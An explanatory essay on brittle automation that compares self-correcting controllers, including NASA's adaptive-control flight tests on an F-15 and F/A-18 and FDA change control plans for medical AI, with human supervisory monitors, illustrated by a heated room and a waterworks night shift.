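# Self-correcting machines and human monitors as answers to brittle automation

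## What makes automation brittle, and three ways of coping with it

Automation is the use of machines, such as thermostats, autopilots, insulin pumps and driverless taxis, to do work that would otherwise need a person's continuous attention. Each machine has an operating range, the set of conditions its designers planned for and tested. Sooner or later conditions leave that range, for example when a sensor freezes, an engine loses power or a road crew shifts the lanes. Some systems then get slowly worse, but brittle ones work almost perfectly up to a certain point and fail abruptly beyond it.

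The term "brittle" comes from materials science, where a brittle material snaps with little warning and a ductile one stretches first. *Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh of General Electric, applies the term to engineered systems such as communication networks. It defines stress as the amount by which a condition exceeds its tolerance, hardness as the level of performance within the tolerance, ductility as the level of performance outside it, and brittleness as hardness divided by ductility. A system can therefore become more brittle when its performance improves within the tolerance but not outside it. The opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, a gradual decline that leaves people time to react. It usually involves a trade-off. A network operator can hold bandwidth in reserve so that fewer calls drop when capacity falls, but the network then serves fewer users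 on an ordinary day.

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, attributes brittleness to limited capacity. Every system has finite resources, so a run of disturbances can use up its ability to respond. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, calls this point saturation and proposes measuring the risk of reaching it by comparing the remaining capacity with what present and coming events will need. He also holds that systems are generally "more brittle than stakeholders realize", partly because capable staff compensate for problems without others noticing. He supports this with case studies, from hospital emergency rooms to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which show a recurring pattern but don't measure how common it is.

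### A heated room under three kinds of control

A small example shows where brittleness comes from. Suppose a room loses 100 W of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and its electric heater can give at most 2,500 W. The occupant wants 20°C. The temperature settles where heat gained equals heat lost, so the room ends up warmer than the outdoors, in degrees, by the heater's output in watts divided by 100.

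The simplest scheme is to leave the heater at a fixed 1,000 W. When it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 20°C. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 10°C, and the heater stays at 1,000 W because nothing measures the room's temperature. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, defines this kind of control, called open-loop control, as control that does not use a measurement of the controlled quantity.

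Closed-loop control does use that measurement. A thermometer, the sensor, sends the room temperature to a controller, which sets the heater's output from the gap between the temperature and the goal. Let the controller give 1,000 W plus 400 W for every degree below 20. With 0°C outside, heat out equals heat in when

100 × T = 1,000 + 400 × (20 − T),

which gives T = 18°C, with the heater at 1,800 W. The shortfall is now 2 degrees where it was 10.

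Boyd derives the general rule in his lecture notes *Feedback control systems*, using an electrically heated plate as the example. Feedback divides the open-loop error by 1 + αk, where α is the number of degrees each watt adds and k is the number of watts the controller adds per degree of error. In the room, α is 0.01 and k is 400, so the divisor is 5. For Boyd's plate the divisor is 11, so a 5°F drop in the surrounding air temperature, which would cool the plate by 5°F under open-loop control, cools it by less than half a degree.

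The room stays 2 degrees short of 20°C because the controller adds power only in proportion to the gap, so it needs some gap in order to give more than 1,000 W. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes the usual solution, integral action, which keeps adding power for as long as any gap lasts and would bring this room to 20°C at 2,000 W. A designer could also raise the 400 W to 4,000 W, which in theory cuts the shortfall to a quarter of a degree. But real rooms and heaters respond late, and a strong correction to an out-of-date reading overshoots, first one way and then the other. Åström and Murray consider this instability the main drawback of feedback. A familiar example is the squeal of a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker.

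Supervisory control adds a person who oversees the loop. The controller still adjusts the heater from minute to minute, while the person sets the 20°C target, checks the room occasionally and steps in when something seems wrong.

### Where the operating range ends

With the window shut, the closed-loop room settles at 18°C plus a fifth of the outdoor temperature, so it cools by only a fifth of a degree for each degree the outdoor temperature falls. This holds down to about −9°C outdoors, when the room is at roughly 16°C and the heater reaches its limit of 2,500 W. Below that, the room cools by a full degree for each further degree outside. According to the Pearson chapter, a house furnace must out-produce the heat loss "on the worst day", so whoever chooses the worst day to design for also sets where the operating range ends.

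On a cold day, feedback keeps the room warmer than the fixed heater does, on both sides of the kink, but it also hides the approach to the limit. As the outdoor temperature falls from 10°C to −5°C, the room cools from 20°C to 17°C, which an occupant might put down to the season. Over the same range, the heater goes from 40 per cent of its capacity to 88 per cent, so the meter on the heater gives a much clearer sign of trouble than the thermometer on the wall.

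Exceeding the limits of automatic control can be more dangerous in an aircraft than in a heated room, which only gets cold. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a 1985 case in which the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for the pull of a failing engine until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

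### Two faults, and what a person would notice

Cold weather is at least something the designer thought about. Two other events, both with 0°C outside, break the controller in different ways.

| Condition | Sensor reading | Heater output | True room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 18°C | 1,800 W | 18°C |
| Window open | about 8°C | 2,500 W | about 8°C |
| Window shut, sensor stuck | 15°C | 2,500 W | 25°C |

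The open window triples the heat loss, to 300 W per degree. At 8°C the controller's formula gives more than 5,000 W, but the heater supplies less than half of that. A better formula, even one with integral action, would not help, because the measurement is correct and the heater lacks power. The boundary between coping and failing is also sharp. If the window were open only a crack and raised the heat loss by half, the room would still hold about 16°C, with the heater running about 45 W below its maximum.

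Anyone in the room would feel the cold and the draught, see the curtain move, and shut the window within a few seconds. The machine can't do this because it has no moving part for shutting windows.

With the window shut and the sensor stuck at 15°C, the controller works exactly as designed, but from a false reading. The reading is five degrees below the goal, so the formula calls for 3,000 W. The heater supplies its maximum of 2,500 W, and the room passes 20°C and keeps warming to 25°C. Only the heater's limit, which left the room cold when the window was open, keeps the temperature from reaching 30°C. A fixed heater could not fail in this way because it uses no sensor. Boyd lists this dependence on the sensor among the disadvantages of feedback.

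An occupant would notice this fault too, by feeling hot while the display read 15°C. Someone watching the display from another building would probably diagnose the wrong fault, because a working sensor would also read 15°C at full power with 0°C outside if a window were ajar. The occupant does better because they can feel the temperature without relying on the sensor. A person who had only the machine's sensor to go by would make the same error as the machine.

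Less dramatic versions of the false reading are common. The Pearson chapter gives an example from one author's home, where new ovens were put against the wall behind the thermostat. On cold days, he freezes in his study when dinner is baking. People can also control the wrong quantity. The chapter includes an unverified story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

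A designer who had anticipated either fault could have handled it with inexpensive parts. A second thermometer would show that the first was stuck, and a switch on the window frame could turn off the heater and sound a buzzer. The difficulty is in handling faults that nobody anticipated.

### Three meanings of "feedback"

People who disagree about automation often agree that it needs more feedback, and mean different things by the word.

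In control engineering, feedback is a measurement that corrects the machine's next action. Suppose a heater has a goal of 20°C, a base output of 1,000 W and an extra 400 W for each degree below the goal. When the thermometer reads 18°C, the heater gives 1,800 W. The feedback changes the heater's output, but all three settings stay as the designer left them.

A controller can also use feedback from past results to change those settings. If it recorded over a cold month that the room was always 2 degrees short and raised its base power from 1,000 W to 2,000 W, the room would then hold 20°C with 0°C outside. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, called this kind of learning "a feedback of policies and not of simple actions" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His example was a telephone exchange, built by the Philips company in the Netherlands, that recorded which numbers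 a subscriber called and gave the frequent ones a more direct connection. Such learning relies on the same sensors as ordinary correction, so a controller that learned from a thermometer stuck at 15°C would raise its base power in a room that was already too hot.

Psychologists and designers often use the term in yet another sense, for a report from the machine to a person. Norman, a cognitive scientist, observes that an autopilot can have every measurement it needs while the crew gets almost no information about what it is doing. He finds this omission understandable, because the designer's job is to make the equipment work, and it works without such reports. In the heated room, the report might be a message on the occupant's phone that the heater has run at full power for an hour. The message doesn't change the heater's output, so it helps only if somebody reads it, understands it and can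 act on it. In the case of the open window, it would get the window shut. If the sensor were stuck, the message would suggest the wrong cause, though it might still bring someone into a room that was plainly too warm.

### Three positions and the two questions between them

Advocates of self-correcting machines want to give the machine more and better feedback, including adaptive control, in which the controller changes its own settings as it runs. A machine measures continuously and reacts faster than a person can, so once designers understand a fault, they can make the machine handle it without human help.

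Those who favour human monitors expect some faults that the designers did not provide for, so they would assign a person to watch for these and intervene. The person can use evidence the machine lacks and take actions it cannot, as when an occupant feels a draught and shuts the window.

Norman takes a third position, that the machine should above all keep people informed. It should report early and continually when it is working harder than usual, so that the people responsible already understand the situation when they have to act.

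These positions overlap, and most real systems borrow from all of them. They part on two questions of fact.

One question is whether people can catch rare failures. The occupant of the heated room could do so easily, being present, awake and uncomfortable. A monitor whose machine has run without fault for a thousand hours has little reason to watch it closely for the next one. Norman has argued, with driverless cars in mind, that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. In *The Human Side of Automation*, he also warns that the successes of partial automation may leave drivers less able to respond when it fails. If he is right, appointing a monitor adds much less safety than it appears to, and the case for informing people holds only if good reports can keep them attentive.

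The other question is whether machines can handle faults that nobody foresaw. Åström and Murray (2006) describe control systems taking over decisions about operating modes and equipment health that human operators used to make. Anyone who expects this trend to continue will expect machines to routinely correct faults that are unforeseen today. Woods, who has been pointing out brittleness in autonomous systems since 1987, complains in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that people play it down in the hope that the next advance in AI or control theory will remove it, while collapses such as the failure of the Texas energy supply keep occurring. His examples show that the problem has lasted, but not that it is unavoidable.

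Norman wrote in 1989 that any competent programmer could make an autopilot watch for one particular trend, such as a growing need for rudder. But the next problem would involve another system and a slightly different anomaly, and he said nobody yet had a method for handling the general case.

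## The case for machines that correct themselves

Control engineers have been working on the general case for decades. Their most direct attempt is a controller that compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, and changes its own settings until the difference shrinks, whatever the cause. It does not look for any particular trend or consult a list of known faults.

NASA fitted such a controller to an F-15 fighter in the 2000s. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, who built and flew it, point out in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that crews have landed some severely damaged aircraft, usually because the pilots were both very skilled and very lucky. They argue that adaptive control could "reduce the amount of skill and luck required" and save a wider range of damaged aircraft.

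Speed is the most obvious advantage. The F-15's controller could revise its settings 80 times a second, while a pilot needs a good fraction of a second to begin a correction. Some failures leave very little time to respond. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth gives the example of an aircraft that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel. Its control system could not handle the resulting change in stability.

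A controller also doesn't tire, and a software improvement can go to every aircraft of the type. A pilot who has learned to fly with a jammed control surface can pass on that skill only by teaching it.

### Settings that follow the conditions

The controller in the heated room used fixed feedback, with settings that never changed. The next step up is gain scheduling, in which the machine switches its settings according to a measured condition. (A "gain" is a number that multiplies a measurement or a command, such as the 400 W that the heater added for each degree of error.) The room's controller would need only an outdoor thermometer to do this. If it set its base output at 100 W for every degree the outdoor temperature was below 20°C, the base would rise from 1,000 W on a 10°C day to 2,000 W on a 0°C day, and the room would stay at 20°C on both.

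Aircraft need gain scheduling because a control surface has much more effect at high speed than at low speed. Engineers pick a set of speeds and altitudes, tune the controller at each, and have the software move between the settings in flight. They can test every entry in the schedule before the aircraft flies, which makes the method predictable.

But a schedule covers only the conditions that somebody thought to measure. The heater's outdoor thermometer can't detect an open window. An aircraft that loses part of its tail still gets the settings for an intact aircraft at the same speed and altitude.

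### How an adaptive controller finds its settings

Adaptive control uses a machine's own errors to adjust the controller's settings. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the goal as real-time control of uncertain systems. In model reference adaptive control, a common version, the designer specifies how an ideal machine would respond, and the controller adjusts itself until the real machine responds the same way.

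Take an aircraft rolling about its long axis. Let x be its roll rate in degrees per second, u the command to the control surfaces, and r the roll rate the pilot requests with the stick. In the simplest description,

dx/dt = a·x + b·u.

Here b is the effect of the control surfaces and a is the damping. Normally a is negative, because the air resists the rolling wings, but after damage its value is unknown.

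The reference model is the response the designer wants:

dxm/dt = −p·xm + q·r,

where xm is the ideal roll rate and p and q are positive numbers that make the aircraft pleasant to fly. The error is e = x − xm. The command to the control surfaces is

u = kx·x + kr·r,

so kx sets how strongly the controller reacts to the measured roll and kr how strongly it reacts to the stick. An ordinary controller keeps both gains fixed. The adaptive one changes them continuously:

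dkx/dt = −γ·x·e·sgn(b)

dkr/dt = −γ·r·e·sgn(b)

The designer chooses the learning rate γ. The term sgn(b) is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of b. Neither rule uses the unknown damping a.

As a made-up example, suppose a is −1, b is 1, and p and q are both 2. Gains of kx = −1 and kr = 2 then make the aircraft respond exactly like the model. Now suppose the pilot is holding a steady roll of 10 degrees per second when damage changes a to +0.17. The air now speeds up the roll instead of slowing it. With fixed gains, the roll rate would climb to 24 degrees per second.

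With adaptation, the aircraft is rolling at 11.1 degrees per second a tenth of a second after the damage, so e is 1.1. Since x, r and e are all positive, both gains start to fall. A lower kx resists the roll more strongly, and a lower kr weakens the response to the stick. With γ at 0.01, the roll rate peaks at just under 15 degrees per second after 0.8 seconds, dips to about 9, and is back within half a degree of 10 after four seconds. The pilot only has to hold the stick still. A γ of 0.1 would change the gains faster, but the roll rate would oscillate more before settling.

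### What the proof guarantees

Engineers trust rules like these because they can prove something about them. There is a pair of gains that would make the damaged aircraft match the model exactly, in this case kx = −2.17 and kr = 2. Let gx and gr be the gaps between the current gains and that pair. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

de/dt = −p·e + b·gx·x + b·gr·r.

The proof then combines the error and the gaps in one quantity, called a Lyapunov function after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov:

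V = ½·e² + (|b| / 2γ)·(gx² + gr²).

V is zero only when the error and both gaps are zero. As time passes, the error contributes the terms b·gx·x·e and b·gr·r·e to the change in V. The update rules contribute the same two terms with the opposite sign, which is the reason for their odd-looking form. The terms cancel and leave

dV/dt = −p·e².

This is never positive, so V never grows. The error and the gains therefore stay bounded and, if the pilot's requests are also bounded, the error shrinks to zero.

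The proof does not guarantee that the controller finds the right gains. In the example, they settle near −1.7 and 1.5, while the right values are −2.17 and 2. The settled gains can hold a steady 10 degrees per second, so the error disappears and the adaptation stops. But the aircraft now responds more sluggishly than the model, so when the pilot next moves the stick, the error returns and the gains start changing again. The gains can both reach the right values only if the pilot's commands vary.

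The proof also rests on several assumptions. The designer must know the sign of b, meaning which way the control surfaces push. The equation must have the right form, so that a matching pair of gains exists. The measurement of x must be accurate and immediate, the control surfaces must be able to deliver any commanded value of u, and nothing else, such as a gust, may disturb the aircraft. The unknown numbers must stay constant or, as Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues say of their own design in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, at least vary slowly compared with the aircraft's motion.

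Proofs that adaptive controllers are stable came after the first flights. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), engineers first used Lyapunov functions to design stable model reference systems in 1966. Full proofs for the step-by-step versions that suit digital computers followed only at the end of the 1970s, and they held only "under some ideal conditions". By then, the crash of the X-15, a rocket plane with an adaptive controller, had set back research.

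### Software that changes itself

Adaptive control adjusts a few numbers in a formula whose form the designer has fixed. Software engineers have tried to go further, with programs that change their own configuration or structure. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) describes the aim as meeting users' goals despite changes that are hard or impossible to deal with before the software runs. It divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which serves the users, and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts the managed one.

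The managing system usually follows a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The loop is called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and the knowledge they share. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the acronym MAPE to Kephart and Chess.

Suppose an online shop wants its pages to load within a second, and on a busy evening they take four. The monitoring step detects this in the logs. The analysis step traces the cause to an overloaded database. The planning step chooses a remedy, perhaps renting another server, which costs money, or switching off personal recommendations, which loses some sales. The execution step makes the change, and the loop starts again by checking whether the pages now load faster. *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022) describes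 the shared knowledge as including past logs, policies and a map of how the system's parts connect.

Choosing between the server and the recommendations means trading off competing requirements, unlike holding a roll rate. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems* counts such trade-offs among the marks of the approach, along with a view of the whole system. But it notes that planning in the simplest of these systems just means picking an action when some condition holds. That is close to gain scheduling and has the same weakness, since the software can pick only from actions that somebody has written for it.

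Learned models need a different kind of correction because the data they receive in use can differ from the data they were trained on, which is called distribution shift. For example, a program trained to find tumours in scans from one make of scanner may do worse when the hospital buys another make. A common remedy is to compare the incoming data, or the model's recent errors, with what was normal in training. When the difference passes a threshold, the system retrains the model on newer examples and replaces the old version if the new one does better on a separate set of test cases.

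Errors are a more reliable trigger for retraining than shifts in the incoming data, but counting them requires knowing the right answers. For a scan, the right answer may come from a biopsy months later, or never. Checking the incoming data for shifts works immediately, but it can trigger retraining for a harmless shift and miss a harmful one.

All these methods make a machine harder to test in advance, because its behaviour next month depends on what happens to it in the meantime. Engineers can accommodate this with runtime assurance, which pairs the complex controller with a simple, thoroughly tested one and adds a monitor that hands control to the simple one when the machine nears a limit. They need the strongest evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works this way.

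NASA's F-15 had a safeguard of the same type. Its adaptive software ran on a research computer with no duplicate, while the main flight control system had four channels. Bomben and colleagues describe a "floating limiter" between the two. Any command outside the limiter's fixed outer boundaries disengaged the adaptive system at once. Inside those boundaries, a narrower window moved slowly to stay centred on recent commands. The adaptive system could therefore make small corrections at full speed and gradually build up a large, lasting correction, as a lopsided aircraft requires. If its commands moved quickly in one direction, they hit the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed them and, if they stayed there, switched the system off.

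### An F-15 with a jammed tail surface

The F-15 tests, which began in 2006 at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, are among the few trials of adaptive control in a full-sized piloted aircraft. The controller used a very simple neural network that multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. An error-driven rule, similar to the rules for kx and kr, adjusted the weights. The team had to show that adaptation could improve the handling by one full level with a simulated failure.

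Those levels come from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how hard an aircraft is to fly, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 make up Level 1, 4 to 6 Level 2, and 7 to 9 Level 3.

One simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. The software did this by altering the movement of the canards, two small wings near the front. Bosworth reports the effect on the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. With the mildest fault, the margin was about 47 degrees with or without adaptation. With the most severe fault flown both ways, it was 17.4 degrees without adaptation and 46.3 degrees with it.

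This is the programme's best result, and the kind the method's supporters predict. The controller restored almost all of the lost margin without any information about the fault. But when the pilot repeated one of the test manoeuvres, the controller's weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The changes brought the aircraft closer to the reference model but used up another part of its stability margin. Bosworth notes that the system measured only error, so it would not respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

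The other failure was a jammed stabilator. An F-15 has two of these movable tail surfaces, which control both pitch and roll. With the left one frozen, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching and a good deal of unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in close formation with another aircraft and rate the handling. Without any failure, they gave ratings of 2 and 3. With the jam, they gave these ratings for the task of holding an exact position:

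| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (trim) | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Normal (trim) | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A liked the adaptation in the 2-degree case and said the aircraft felt "more like the baseline airplane", but the adaptation made matters worse for Pilot B. Both ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of sync with the aircraft's response, so that each correction adds to the next swing.

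Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight, which fed rolling motion into the pitch control. An increase in another weight would have cancelled the harm, but that weight hardly changed because the designers had set the network to ignore errors below a threshold. They had set the threshold at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in a healthy aircraft, to stop the network from adapting when nothing was wrong. The errors during the oscillation stayed below it. A lower threshold would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to errors that don't matter.

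Pilot A's two ratings without adaptation complicate the comparison. When the pilot first flew with the jam, he or she found the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and rated it 5. On a later date, the pilot rated the same failure 3, having learned to compensate, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. The adaptive controller was therefore mostly compared with pilots who had practised the emergency. Pilots get no such practice in a real emergency, so the controller's advantage might well be larger. The tests can't confirm this because an interruption on the first day prevented the matching flight with adaptation.

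The team then redesigned the controller. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found that one of the network's inputs came from the same error that drove its learning. The input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction only. Delays of four or five computing steps, about a twentieth of a second, made this worse by creating errors that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error and made the weight grow further.

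The new version dropped that input, slowed its learning during violent manoeuvres and let unneeded weights fade. With the stabilator jammed at trim, the average rating for holding position was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original controller and 3 with the new one. In a series of side-to-side rolls, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the new controller. Burken and colleagues warn that there were too few pilot ratings to be definitive. The improvement also depended on engineers who studied the flight records on the ground, because the first controller had no way to remove its own faulty input.

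### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

NASA's next experiments tested whether a simpler controller would do as well and be easier to certify. In 2011 its pilots flew an F/A-18 fighter with three versions, each added to the same conventional controller. The simplest had in effect one adjustable gain for pitch and one for roll, with update rules much like the rule for kx. The intermediate version added terms to prevent over-adaptation and slow the learning in large manoeuvres. The most complex also had a separate correction for outside disturbances in each axis.

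Hanson and colleagues report the tests with no failure and those with lost damping, including a 117 per cent loss of roll damping, the same proportion as in the worked example. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, reports the tests with a frozen stabilator and those with a fault that made roll commands leak into pitch. The pilots had to move into position relative to another aircraft and then hold that position.

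| Simulated failure | Effect of adaptation on the pilots' ratings |
|---|---|
| None | The two simpler versions stayed in Level 1. The most complex fell to a 5 for moving into position. |
| 80% loss of pitch damping | All three versions made moving into position easier, with little or no gain in holding it. |
| 117% loss of roll damping | All three made moving into position easier. The most complex restored Level 1 for holding it. |
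| Roll commands leaking into pitch | The most complex version restored the ratings of the intact aircraft for holding position. |
| Left stabilator frozen | No consistent gain. |

The worst episode happened with the intermediate version, during the loss of roll damping. The adaptive gain had reached the value that cancelled the failure when turbulent air from the other aircraft's wingtip began to roll the F/A-18 steadily to one side. The update rule treated this roll as error and moved the gain away from the correct value until it was the same size with the opposite sign. That roughly doubled the effect of the failure and set off a severe oscillation. Hanson and colleagues say that a filter to remove such steady errors would correct the problem.

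The ratings also cast doubt on the controllers' objective. The update rules reduce the gap between the aircraft and the reference model, and all three versions usually did that. But with the frozen stabilator, the pilots rated the most complex version about the same as no adaptation, although it cut the error in both pitch and roll. In other flights they complained that the aircraft had become unpredictable. Pilots also adapt to the aircraft, and its feel is harder to learn when its settings keep changing. The proof does not account for this because it covers the error e and includes no model of the pilot.

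Certification was the other obstacle. Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not yet certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. Spacecraft engineers adopted adaptive control sooner. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes a method that NASA developed for rockets and included in the baseline autopilot design of its Space Launch System. The method adjusts one overall gain in the attitude control system, so there is much less to verify than with a network of weights. A rocket under autopilot also has no pilot whose inputs could conflict with the controller's adjustments.

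### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem. They approve one version of a product, but a machine-learning model may need many updates after that. If each update requires a new application, the manufacturer has a reason not to update an ageing model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has responded with predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan as part of its original marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks.

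For the tumour-finding program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. It would specify where the images come from, which test cases the new version must pass and how many tumours it must find before release. To make the program detect a different disease, the manufacturer would have to submit a new application.

The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, manufacturers can use a plan in all three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for those with the highest risk. The guidance also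 covers labelling and quality control, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

A change control plan allows a more cautious kind of self-correction than the F-15's. The limits on the weights in the F-15's controller restricted how much it could adjust, but it could still respond to any fault that produced an error. A change control plan also specifies which changes are allowed, so it works best for problems the manufacturer can predict, such as a new scanner. If the model starts to fail for a reason nobody predicted, the fix may well fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer will then have to go back to the FDA.

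## The case for human monitors

The hospital still has patients to scan while the manufacturer prepares that application. Suppose the tumour-finding program has started to miss tumours because the hospital changed its contrast dye. A radiologist who knows about the new dye can stop relying on the program that afternoon, read the scans unaided and tell the manufacturer what changed. The radiologist can do this even if the program's designers never considered a change of dye.

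People who favour human monitors base their case on such outside knowledge. They also point out that a person can change a goal that no longer makes sense, while a controller keeps working toward the goal it was given. And when something goes badly wrong, the public expects somebody to explain it and take responsibility, which no controller can do.

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014), an engineer at Duke University, sorts work by how much uncertainty it involves. She would give machines the well-practised skills, such as holding an aircraft's heading and height, if the sensors are reliable. People do these worse, partly because they struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Machines can also follow many rules and procedures. But she calls optimisation programs, such as route planners, "notoriously brittle" because they consider only the variables that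 designers thought important and could quantify.

Cummings's example of judgement beyond the rules is the 2009 landing on the Hudson River. The captain of an Airbus with no working engines chose to land on the river rather than try for a nearby airport, while the aircraft's computers trimmed it and worked out the best gliding speed. An adaptive controller like the F-15's might have helped with the gliding, but the pilot would still have had to choose where to land, because such a controller only changes how an aircraft follows commands. Cummings also describes Air France 447, which crashed the same year after ice caused false instrument readings. She attributes that crash to pilots who had not gained the knowledge or expertise to cope. Her argument therefore favours experienced people, but automation gives people fewer chances to gain experience.

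### One shift at a waterworks

The standard account of the monitor's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described supervisory control as two nested loops. The inner loop is the computer's own feedback, and the outer loop runs through the human supervisor. The outer loop is usually slower because the supervisor may be far away or look after several machines in turn.

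Sheridan listed six functions for the person in 1984, but a later version of the list has five. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary of that version, gives them in the order they occur: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

In a hypothetical example, an operator works the night shift at a small waterworks. Pumps fill a tank that supplies the town, and a controller adjusts them to keep the water 4 metres deep.

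Her planning starts with the day shift's notes. The fire brigade will test its hydrants at six in the morning, so she wants an extra half metre in the tank by then. She teaches the controller this plan by entering a target of 4.5 metres for half past five and setting an alarm to sound if the level falls below 3 metres.

Monitoring takes up most of the night. At two o'clock the tank is at 4 metres and the controller reports no fault. But the pumps are delivering 160 cubic metres an hour, and the town normally uses about 100 at that time. As with the heater on a cold day, the extra output is masking a problem. The operator remembers from the notes that contractors were digging on Mill Lane.

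She sends a fitter, who finds a burst main. Closing the valve at once would cut off the hospital, so she lets the main leak for an hour, losing 60 cubic metres of water, while the hospital switches to its own reserve tank. Then she has the fitter close the valve, and she cancels the hydrant test. Unlike the controller, which could work only towards a water level, she could weigh that level against the needs of the wards.

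At the end of the shift, she uses what she learned to add an alarm for any night flow above 130 cubic metres an hour. The machine will detect the next burst of that size without her.

Someone who prefers self-correcting machines would object that the designer should have included that alarm, and real waterworks do monitor night flow for leaks. Defenders of the operator can reply, as Norman did about autopilots, that the next problem will be different.

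Sheridan's 1984 report contains a mathematical version of this reply. He separates a model's knowledge, meaning how firmly it settles on one state of the world, from its calibration, meaning how well its expectations match the truth or some other reference. If p is the probability that the model gives to a state and q is the reference probability, one measure of poor calibration is the sum, over all the states, of

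q × log(q / p).

The sum becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability, multiplies the old value by the weight of the evidence, so zero stays zero.

Suppose the waterworks' software can attribute high flow only to heavy demand or a faulty meter. Its probability of a burst main stays at zero, however many people report water in the road. The operator starts with a probability of, say, 1 in 100, but a flooded road is 500 times as likely with a burst as without one. After the reports, her probability rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 0.99), or about 83 per cent. If she had been certain that the main could not burst, the flood would not have changed her probability either.

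### Which tasks to automate, and how far

How well the operator can do her job depends on how the designers divide the work between her and the machine. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model for dividing it. The model covers four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

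They measure the degree on a ten-level scale, which Cummings reproduces. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, a few of them, or just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

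The waterworks operates at several levels at once:

| Function | Example | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Meters record the flow, and the operator sees it if she opens the right page | 8 |
| Analysing information | The operator compares the flow with a normal night | 1 |
| Choosing an action (pumps) | The controller sets the speed and displays it on request | 8 |
| Choosing an action (chlorine) | Software proposes a dose and waits for approval | 5 |
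| Carrying out an action | A fitter closes the valve on Mill Lane by hand | 1 |

Analysis was the weak point here. The meters had recorded the extra flow, but no software compared it with a normal night. Automating that comparison would have drawn the operator's attention to the leak and still left her to choose between supplying the hospital and saving the water.

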